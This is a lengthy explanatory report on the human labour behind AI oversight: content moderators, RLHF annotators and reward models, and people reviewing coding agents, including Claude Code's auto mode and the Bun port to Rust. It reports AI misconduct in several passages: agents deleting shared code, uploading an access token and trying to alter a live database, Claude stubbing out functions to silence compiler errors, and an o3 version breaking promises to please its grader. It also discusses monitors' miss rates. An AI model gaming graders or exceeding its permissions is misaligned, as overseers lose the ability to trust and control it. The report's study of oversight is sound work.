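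TikTok's worldwide figures changed even faster. In the last quarter of 2025, software removed 87 percent of the 175 million videos that TikTok took down, based on the numbers in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the next quarter it removed 97 percent of 184 million, according to IT-Online. Removals not made by software fell from 22.7 million to 6 million. Such an abrupt change suggests that TikTok moved a threshold, launched new software or changed how it counts.

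The share of removed videos that TikTok later reinstated stayed at 4.8 percent, which is some evidence that the additional automation did not produce a wave of wrongful removals like YouTube's in 2020. But this rate does not measure how many harmful videos the software missed, which is what moderators worry about. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, says in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) that moderators protect the public from what the software lets through. TikTok's 97 percent figure does not measure this either, because it is a share of removed videos and so excludes any that everyone missed.

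In August 2025 TikTok announced it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London, shortly before they were due to vote on union recognition. The Communication Workers Union argued that the company was replacing experienced staff with immature software, and former moderators accused it of trying to break the union, which TikTok denies. In Berlin, moderators had gone on strike that July over a plan to replace their team of about 150 with AI and outside contractors. The layoffs are therefore an unreliable measure of what software can do. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, similarly reports that platforms cutting hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain were moving some of the work elsewhere.

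Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026). By the end of the year, it aims to have language models handle over 90 percent of human review requests for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The title of Hutchinson's article, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is misleading because the target is a share of requests, not staff. If the volume of posts grows or the remaining cases take longer, the number of staff will fall by less than 90 percent.

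Meta (2026) makes a serious case for the change. It says its new systems, in early tests, found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had noticed. The systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. A company can expand software moderation in any of these languages as soon as demand rises, whereas it would first have to recruit and train human moderators who speak, for example, Maltese. Software can also spare people from repeatedly viewing graphic material. Meta says people will still make the most important decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

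The company also told the *Financial Times* that since March its language models had made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more violations. That is a modest advantage. If reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time, the models would be wrong 8.7 percent of the time, making 261,000 mistakes on 3 million reviews a day instead of 300,000. The improvement would be worth having, especially if it saved billions of dollars a year, but one model tends to repeat the same mistake everywhere, while thousands of reviewers make more varied ones. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results from one model would not automatically apply to the other.

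Some Meta employees say the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, a network of digital rights groups, warns that the cuts could do the most harm in countries where online abuse can quickly turn into violence. It cites the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk dismissed much of its safety staff. X also reinstated banned accounts and changed its policies, so the rise cannot be blamed entirely on the staff cuts. But Meta's average accuracy doesn't rule out the harm APC fears, because a model can be better on average and still be worse in Sinhala or Pashto.

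Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Slang, scams and political conflicts change, so Meta will still need new human judgments to train and test the models, though it may need far fewer than a full review operation produced. If it stops paying people to check random samples and collects judgments only from difficult cases and appeals, it could lose track of how the models perform on ordinary posts.

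### Judgment under a quota

The information scholar Sarah Roberts was among the first to study moderators closely. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), she interviewed moderators in the United States, the Philippines and elsewhere. At a Silicon Valley company she calls MegaTech, they were contractors with fixed terms, and a separate group of employees wrote the policies. Moderators told her that the company left up some violent videos from the war in Syria but removed similar ones from Mexico's drug war. They applied this distinction many times but had no part in making it.

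*The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton's investigation for The Verge, describes a contractor's office in Phoenix that moderated for Facebook. A moderator there might handle 400 posts a day and spend less than 30 seconds on each. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions every week, with a target of 95 percent accuracy. Accuracy meant agreement with the auditors, so a moderator who was unsure had reason to guess what an auditor would say. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing their scores.

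A sample of 50 is too small to show reliably whether a moderator meets the target. Three mistakes lower the score to 94 percent, which is below the target. By chance alone, someone whose true accuracy is exactly 95 percent would make at least three mistakes in 46 percent of weeks, and someone whose true accuracy is 97 percent would do so in 19 percent. The single bad weeks that made some moderators fear for their jobs were therefore partly due to chance. Combining eight weeks of audits would give a much fairer score without extra checking.

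The work can also make people ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for a study published in 2024 and found that over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. A survey at one point in time cannot prove that the material caused the distress, and it leaves out people who had already quit, who may have left because they were suffering most.

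There is less evidence on whether these conditions make moderators' decisions worse. Distress and haste probably have some effect, but the published studies mostly measure health, and the companies hold the decision records that researchers would need to link health to performance. Newton reported from interviews that some moderators in Phoenix had begun to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed, which could make them less likely to recognize a false claim. Turnover could also make decisions worse, because MegaTech's contractors had to leave after a year, when they presumably knew the rules well, and new people had to learn them.

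Roberts's and Newton's accounts cover American offices before 2020, and conditions may have improved. Meta says that it requires contractors to provide psychological support and that reviewers get extensive training. Support and training do not remove the pressure of a quota, and Meta does not publish how many posts a reviewer handles in a day.

TikTok's figures give a rough idea of how much moderation work is missing from removal counts. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and people were involved in about 6 million of these, or about 15 per moderator per working day. If TikTok's moderators work at anything like the pace in Phoenix, they spend most of the day on posts that stay up, on appeals and on checking. Clearing innocent posts protects users as much as removing harmful ones.

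By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, a moderator has power over the post on her screen because she can remove it or leave it up. She may lack the knowledge to use that power well if she has 30 seconds and cannot see the conversation around the post. A weekly score also gives her a reason to aim for agreement rather than the right answer. She has almost no power over the system, since she cannot move the threshold, rewrite the rule, or see the posts the software does not show her. Her decisions shape later versions of the software, but so do those of thousands of others, and she does not choose what it learns from them.

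The people who can change the system are the policy staff, the engineers who set thresholds and the managers who decide how many reviewers to employ. They depend on moderators to notice when a classifier is failing, so a platform could improve its oversight considerably by giving moderators a way to report failures and paid time to do it. If fifty moderators reported in one morning that a classifier was flagging news photographs as terrorism, an engineer could suspend it that afternoon, without waiting for appeals to accumulate.

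## The annotators and graders behind language models

The annotators who train language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, produce training data as their whole job, while content moderators produce it as a by-product of deciding what stays on a platform. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It can then continue a passage but often fails to answer a plain question, so companies pay annotators for the examples and judgments that turn it into an assistant.

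### What the annotators do

Some annotators write questions a user might ask and the answers a good assistant would give. Others rank several of the model's answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the journalist Josh Dzieza's report on more than 30 of these workers, describes more elaborate tasks. Many workers now write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Others grade answers against the rubrics, or grade the rubrics themselves. Some projects accept only "stumpers," requests that the current model gets wrong.

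Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a workplace. They get their own email accounts and calendars and write a hundred or more documents, for example about whether an invented mining company should enter the data-center business. A second team uses the documents to devise requests that the model fails to fulfil, then writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. Single questions can also be demanding, such as one quoted by Palazzolo in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?*, in which OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarize laboratory methods for testing how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression.

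Some other workers test models by trying to provoke harmful, biased or false answers, and others label abusive material to train filters to recognize it. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) cites a Time investigation that found OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content.

People also grade products already in use. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya scored real users' conversations with a chatbot. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. On an earlier project, nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for.

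### How one comparison trains a reward model

Companies cannot pay people to read every answer a model produces during training, so they train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people would think of an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes InstructGPT's 40 labelers, whom OpenAI recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI.

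In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the project, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model gives each answer in a pair a score, *r*, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

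P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point below answer B, which gives A a 27 percent chance, and the labeler chooses A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, by more than it would if the reward model had already scored A higher. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

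The reward model saves a great deal of labor. If annotators spend five minutes on each of 50,000 comparisons, they work for about 4,200 hours. The model can then score 5 million answers, which would take people almost 240 working years at five minutes each.

The scores can only be as good as the comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and OpenAI had only one person's opinion for most comparisons. Among so many comparisons, a habit that labelers share can do much more damage than an isolated mistake. If hurried labelers tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to favor length when it scores all 5 million answers.

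### How many people there are

No lab has published a current count of the people who train its models. Fraizer reports that the number of contractors on Google's AI projects is not public. When asked about the raters at GlobalLogic, one of its suppliers, Google said they "are employees of Hitachi," GlobalLogic's parent company. GlobalLogic started with 25 specialist raters in May 2023 and had 1,800 raters by January 2025. After layoffs, it had about 1,400 in May 2025. A union organizer estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

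The suppliers publish larger numbers, mostly of people they could call on. According to 凤凰网, Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, while Surge AI advertises its Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. Mercor said that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models.

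Mercor's finances suggest that the weekly figure is a much better guide to its workforce. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Split among five million people, the contractors' share of about $409 million would be $82 each for six months. Split among 30,000, it would be about $525 each a week, which is plausible for part-time work. At an average of $50 an hour, the money would pay for the equivalent of 9,300 full-time workers. More than 30,000 people probably work for Mercor over a year, because projects start and stop and different people work each week.

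| Measure | InstructGPT, 2022 | Google's raters at GlobalLogic, 2025 | Mercor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 40 labelers | About 1,400 in May | About 30,000 working each week |
| People on duty | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Intervention rate | Not meaningful for build-time labor | Not given | Not meaningful for build-time labor |
| Share of decisions touched | Not given | Not given | Not given |
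| Human time per task | Not given | 5 minutes on some projects, according to workers | 3.5 to 8 hours on one worker's project |

Contracts make it harder for outsiders to count these workers. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. They may not name the client even to colleagues, so even the workers can't count how many people serve one lab.

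### Experts, AI feedback and automatic tests

The labs have been buying more specialized labor. American data workers who answered a 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng) attributes the change to the older ratings having produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work.

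Programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs and gives the right result. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from the results without a person reading any of them. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the labs pay professionals to write rubrics to use instead.

Labs also use AI to make judgments that people used to make. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model replaces people in comparing answers for harmfulness, using a short list of written principles. Business Standard (2025), summarizing a Wired report, says internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic is training a Google system that could take over its raters' work.

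Some researchers expect simulated software environments to replace human feedback in some settings. In these environments, a model practices tasks and gets automatic feedback. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments, in 2026. People still have to design the environments and decide what counts as success, but they do so once for a large number of attempts. The invented figures below illustrate how much feedback each method produces from the same amount of a person's time.

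| Method | Human work | Answers scored | Human time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 5 minutes on one answer | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Reward model | 50,000 comparisons at 5 minutes each | 5 million | 3 seconds |
| Rubric with an automatic grader | 8 hours on one task | 500 | 58 seconds |
| Automatic test of code | 1 hour on one test | 5,000 | 0.7 seconds |

Only direct rating requires a person to read the answer being scored. Even so, the labs are buying more human work from Mercor. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor does, however, expect to spend a smaller share of its revenue on people. It forecasts a gross margin of 56 percent in 2030, which would leave at most 44 percent of revenue for contractors.

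### Whether fewer, better judgments are enough

A model arguably needs good human judgments more than it needs many of them. A lawyer who spends eight hours working out what a good contract review must contain may improve a model more than hundreds of people who glance at two reviews and choose the one that reads better. InstructGPT provides some support for this. Evaluators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The work of about 40 people thus improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. However, OpenAI didn't compare its labelers with a larger, more hurried group, so the result shows that a small workforce can be enough, but not that it is better.

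Whether to hire experts or more ordinary raters depends on why hurried raters make mistakes. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 65 percent of the time. If nine of them make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 83 percent of the time. Nine five-minute ratings at $15 an hour cost about $11, which buys less than two minutes from a lawyer at $400 an hour. A crowd is therefore a bargain when errors are independent. Experts are worth their price when ordinary raters would all make the same mistake, such as choosing an answer because it sounds confident without knowing that it misstates the law, because adding more raters won't correct it.

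A rubric can also spread mistakes. If its author forgets to require that a contract review mention a deadline, the automatic grader won't penalize any answer that leaves it out. At Mercor, other workers review the rubrics, and a few extra minutes of human attention probably help most at this step.

### Five minutes to check an answer

Much of the evidence about rating quality comes from people who work on Google's products. In 2023, contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Two years later, a rater on a Google project told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another, employed by the contractor Telus, said he might have to check a three-hour video for rule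 violations but would get paid for only five minutes, enough time to watch less than 3 percent of it at normal speed.

The survey covered 160 workers at 28 suppliers, not all of them working for Google. Of the 69 percent who had to meet estimated times, more than half said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Many workers escalated or skipped tasks for lack of time, 33 percent of them frequently. This can bias the data even if every completed rating is right, because long and difficult answers are the most likely to go unrated.

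Instructions were another problem. Only 14 percent of respondents found the standards for their work completely clear, and 46 percent said that at least several times a week they got tasks they were not adequately trained for. One fact-checker described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession. A GlobalLogic rater had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers she saw. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic restricted its online social channels during working hours and discouraged some staff from asking each other too many questions.

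Google also changed its instructions for raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The old instruction, quoted by Android Authority, was to skip any task for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)." In December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters that they could no longer skip such tasks, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which gives a cardiology question as an example. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that Google now encourages raters to judge the parts they understand.

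Raters with no medical training can still judge whether a medical answer is readable and responds to the question, so their ratings can be useful if Google keeps the rating for each part separate. If Google combines them into one overall score, however, a well-written answer with a dangerous error may score higher than a clumsy one that is correct. When raters skipped a task, Google at least knew that it needed to find a specialist, such as a cardiologist.

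A union helped run the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to reply. The results also describe working conditions and do not measure how many ratings were wrong. Google could measure this by having two groups of raters judge the same answers, one with five minutes for the task and the other with half an hour, and then having specialists check both sets of ratings.

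### Annotators who use chatbots

A worker under time pressure can also ask a chatbot to do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize research abstracts. The researchers recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a program to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

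*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up by an overlapping group, put language model use at around 30 percent when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Both studies used summarizing tasks, which are unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the first cautions that the result may not hold for other tasks. Both are also three years old, and neither covers the highly paid experts that labs now prefer.

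Experts face the same temptation. 凤凰网 describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that would defeat a model. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change the request so that they could not answer it, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. A television writer on other Mercor projects did the work himself but turned off the timer while he read instructions or when he ran over the time limit, so his recorded times were too short. A manager who relied on them might cut the limit further.

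When annotators secretly use AI, it is worse for a lab than choosing to use AI feedback. A lab that has a model compare answers knows which model it is and can test its judgment. But if the lab buys human comparisons and unknowingly gets a chatbot's, it will train its reward model to predict the chatbot's preferences, and may then use the same kind of data to check whether people like the result.

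### Training a model to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and gave them opposite beliefs about what an automatic grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller in an earlier version, at 40 against 24 percent, which suggests that further training had made the model more responsive to its grader.

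The grader in that experiment was software, but people's comparisons, rubrics and tests often determine what such software rewards. The model can therefore learn flaws that those people fail to check for. If raters with five minutes per answer never open the cited sources, invented sources can earn the same reward as real ones. A model that has learned what its grader checks might then cite real sources in tests where someone opens them and invented ones elsewhere.

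## Software agents and the people who review their work

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, so it can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Its user describes the task, approves or refuses commands, reads the code changes and runs tests. The user also fixes what the agent breaks and answers to an employer or customers for the result. Some of the user's work, such as supplying a missing password, only lets the agent continue. Approving commands and reading changes are supposed to provide oversight, but agents now produce more commands and changes than people can review carefully.

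### Approving commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or modifying files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to "approval fatigue," where people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent and says developers can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

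A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people often reject a plan because they want something else, and it is easier to notice that a plan differs from what they want than to notice a dangerous command.

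An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

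The testers did far worse than the observers in the classic vigilance experiments, perhaps because they also had a programming task to finish. But they had no code of their own at stake, so developers protecting a real project might do better.

As users gain experience with an agent, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.

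Anthropic's interpretation of the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring is only partly convincing. People supplied missing context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, but in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent they already had the help they needed. Users who have approved everything in advance can also refuse an action only by interrupting, so some of the increase in interruptions replaces refusals.

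The same study found less human involvement in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified the actions using data that leaves out any review done elsewhere, so the true shares may be higher.

### A model that approves commands

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which sends approval requests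 to a separate reviewer agent.

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, however long the session had run. It missed 116, and the testers stopped six of those, so requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers had caught these 116 at the same rate as the other dangerous commands, they would have stopped about 17. The commands auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might review them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

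Anthropic had earlier tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The company warned that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it should not replace that kind of review on high-stakes infrastructure.

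Few users are that careful. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. The controlled experiment is better evidence, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

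### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the AI usage cost around $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

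No single person could have read all of this code in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, reading the original code alone would take about 1,340 hours, and 11 days have only 264. The change that Sumner merged into the main version added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 29 people reading eight hours a day for all 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and 195 people would have to read at the same time to keep up.

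Most of the checking was therefore automatic. After one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two others looked for ways it could fail, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. In one case they caught plausible-looking code that would have freed the same memory twice. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which more copies of Claude fixed. The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which could test both versions of Bun because it is written in a different language from either. On one version of Linux, it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks.

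Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read the resulting guides. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He also read "a lot of the code," but much of his work was on the process. When the copies of Claude began to undo one another's changes, he altered their instructions. When they removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He merged the port on May 14, after every test passed on all six platforms and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

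This is a reasonable example of oversight without reading every line. Sumner knew the old code well, could stop the work at any time and corrected the cause of a fault instead of each instance. An engineer who did not know the code might have accepted the empty functions because they made the errors disappear.

By July 8 the team knew of 19 regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and had fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust omits from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers and broke for users. Elsewhere, Claude left a temporary value with a comment saying a later phase would replace it. That value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. According to Sumner,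 two AI reviewers checked every line of the first draft. They may have accepted the value because the comment called it temporary, but nobody came back to it.

Other problems involved memory safety, which was the reason for the port. Within days of the merge, someone reported on GitHub, which hosts the code, that a function Rust treated as safe could refer to memory that was no longer valid (*Bun Rust Rewrite*, 2026). The team added a tool that looks for such faults, and *2026 W20* (2026) records that the same work fixed a serious one. Some faults were older than the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) harshly criticizes the quality of the original code. Kelley created Zig and is hardly neutral, but one of the 19 regressions exposed an old counting error that Claude had copied.

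The port also brought clear improvements. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, ran the same script on both versions. The old version leaked memory, and its memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

Sumner counted 19 regressions in a million lines six weeks before the first stable release, so the count may be incomplete. If it were complete, one regression for every 53,000 lines would be an excellent rate. The stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes an October update that fixed 166 more issues, but doesn't indicate how many came from the port. "One engineer in 11 days" also leaves out everyone who had built up the test suite, without which nobody could have merged the code responsibly.

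### Changes waiting for review

Agents continued to propose changes to Bun after the port. On GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request and stays open until someone accepts or closes it. Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27 in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a net increase of about 67 a day. Reviewing the July 27 backlog at ten minutes per request would have taken one person about ten weeks of full-time work.

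In August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). In the previous month, the automated account had saved 15,800 sets of changes, compared with 790 from Sumner, who said that most pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude." Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics of the port. A long queue is not harmful in itself, because a pull request doesn't change the code until it is merged, and many of these may be duplicates that the team will close unread. But useful repairs can get lost among them, and the team will be tempted to let software decide what to merge.

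Smaller increases can also overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic says that among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though these users may already have been more productive. Suppose a team's reviewers are busy 70 percent of the time and each pull request takes as long to review as before. If the number of pull requests rises by 25 percent, the reviewers are busy 87.5 percent of the time, and by the simple queueing formula the average wait for review triples.

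There is less evidence on how many faults get through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the rate at which AI-introduced errors escape human review among the things nobody has measured well. Agents also affect how people review. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from people checking the work themselves toward relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This saves time, but the reviewer then depends on the agent to choose the right tests.

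### What AI labs disclose about their own agents

AI companies use coding agents to build the next generation of AI, so a missed fault could affect a model that millions of people use. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for all internal use of Claude Code. It has also described some incidents from its log, in which agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic says auto mode later stopped an agent from shutting down processes in a way that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors.

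These examples are useful but give no rates. Anthropic does not say how many similar actions got through, what share of its AI-written code a person reads, or how many employees investigate incidents. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of Google's new code, but the statement does not indicate how closely anyone reviews that code.

| Measure | Claude Code users | Bun port | Anthropic's own staff |
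|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Not given | One engineer during the 11 days | Not given |
| People on duty | Usually one user per session | One engineer for up to about 64 agents | Not given |
| Intervention rate | Interruptions in 5 to 9 percent of turns | Not given | 3.3 interventions per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August |
| Share of decisions touched | Depends on the user's settings | An unknown share of the lines | Not given |
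| Seconds per decision | Not given | Less than one per line, had Sumner read every line without sleeping | Not given |

Interventions at Anthropic fell while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Better work by Claude probably explains some of the fall, but users may also have been checking less.

### Demand, capacity and achievement

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They distinguish how much oversight the work needs (oversight demand) from how much the available people and tools could provide (oversight capacity) and how much they actually provide (oversight achieved). The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

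Suppose a lab's agents produce work that needs 100 hours of careful checking a week. Its reviewers could do 60 hours, but because of their deadlines they do only 40. The gap is 60 hours. Using the reviewers' full capacity would reduce it to 40, and closing it completely would take more people, better tools or less output. If the agents then double their output and better tools double the reviewers' capacity, but the reviewers still do only 40 hours of checking, the gap grows to 160 hours, even though the lab might appear to have kept up.

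Counting hours is a simplification, because an hour from someone who understands the code is worth more than an hour from someone who doesn't. Automation can also widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than a person's thoughts, and they free researchers from routine work. But they also give researchers more to check, and researchers who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find errors.

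The paper proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight.

| Metric | What it tracks | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted sabotage that the lab's checks catch | Capacity | An AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Researchers' time spent on oversight | Achievement | Time says little about quality |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Achievement and the gap | Counts only the defects that someone finds |
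| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Demand | Misses attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Capacity and achievement | Headcount also changes for unrelated reasons |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Demand | Permission does not show how often the AI uses it |

Other metrics include AI's performance on research tasks and its role in high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues think companies tracking oversight could most easily start with the permission lists, time records and surveys about high-stakes decisions. The record of defects would take the most effort, though it tracks the gap most directly. Such a record would have been useful for the Bun port. Sumner published the number of known regressions but not which lines a person had read, so nobody can tell whether his reading prevented any others.

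### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." A user has to pursue her own goal while judging an agent's plans, commands and results, which arrive faster than she can follow. She starts to approve them by habit and, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, loses the skills she needs to notice a fault.

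Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can use approvals as a training signal, a step that Bainbridge's chemical plants did not have. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training will reward confident summaries, which make the next fault harder to notice. Rushed raters can distort a reward model in the same way, but here the users are the raters and may not know it.

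The paper divides its remedies between the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Builders can have users record their own view before they see the agent's, group related changes into one review, and reserve approval requests for actions that need human judgment. Employers can schedule breaks and rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. Employers can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, although the paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

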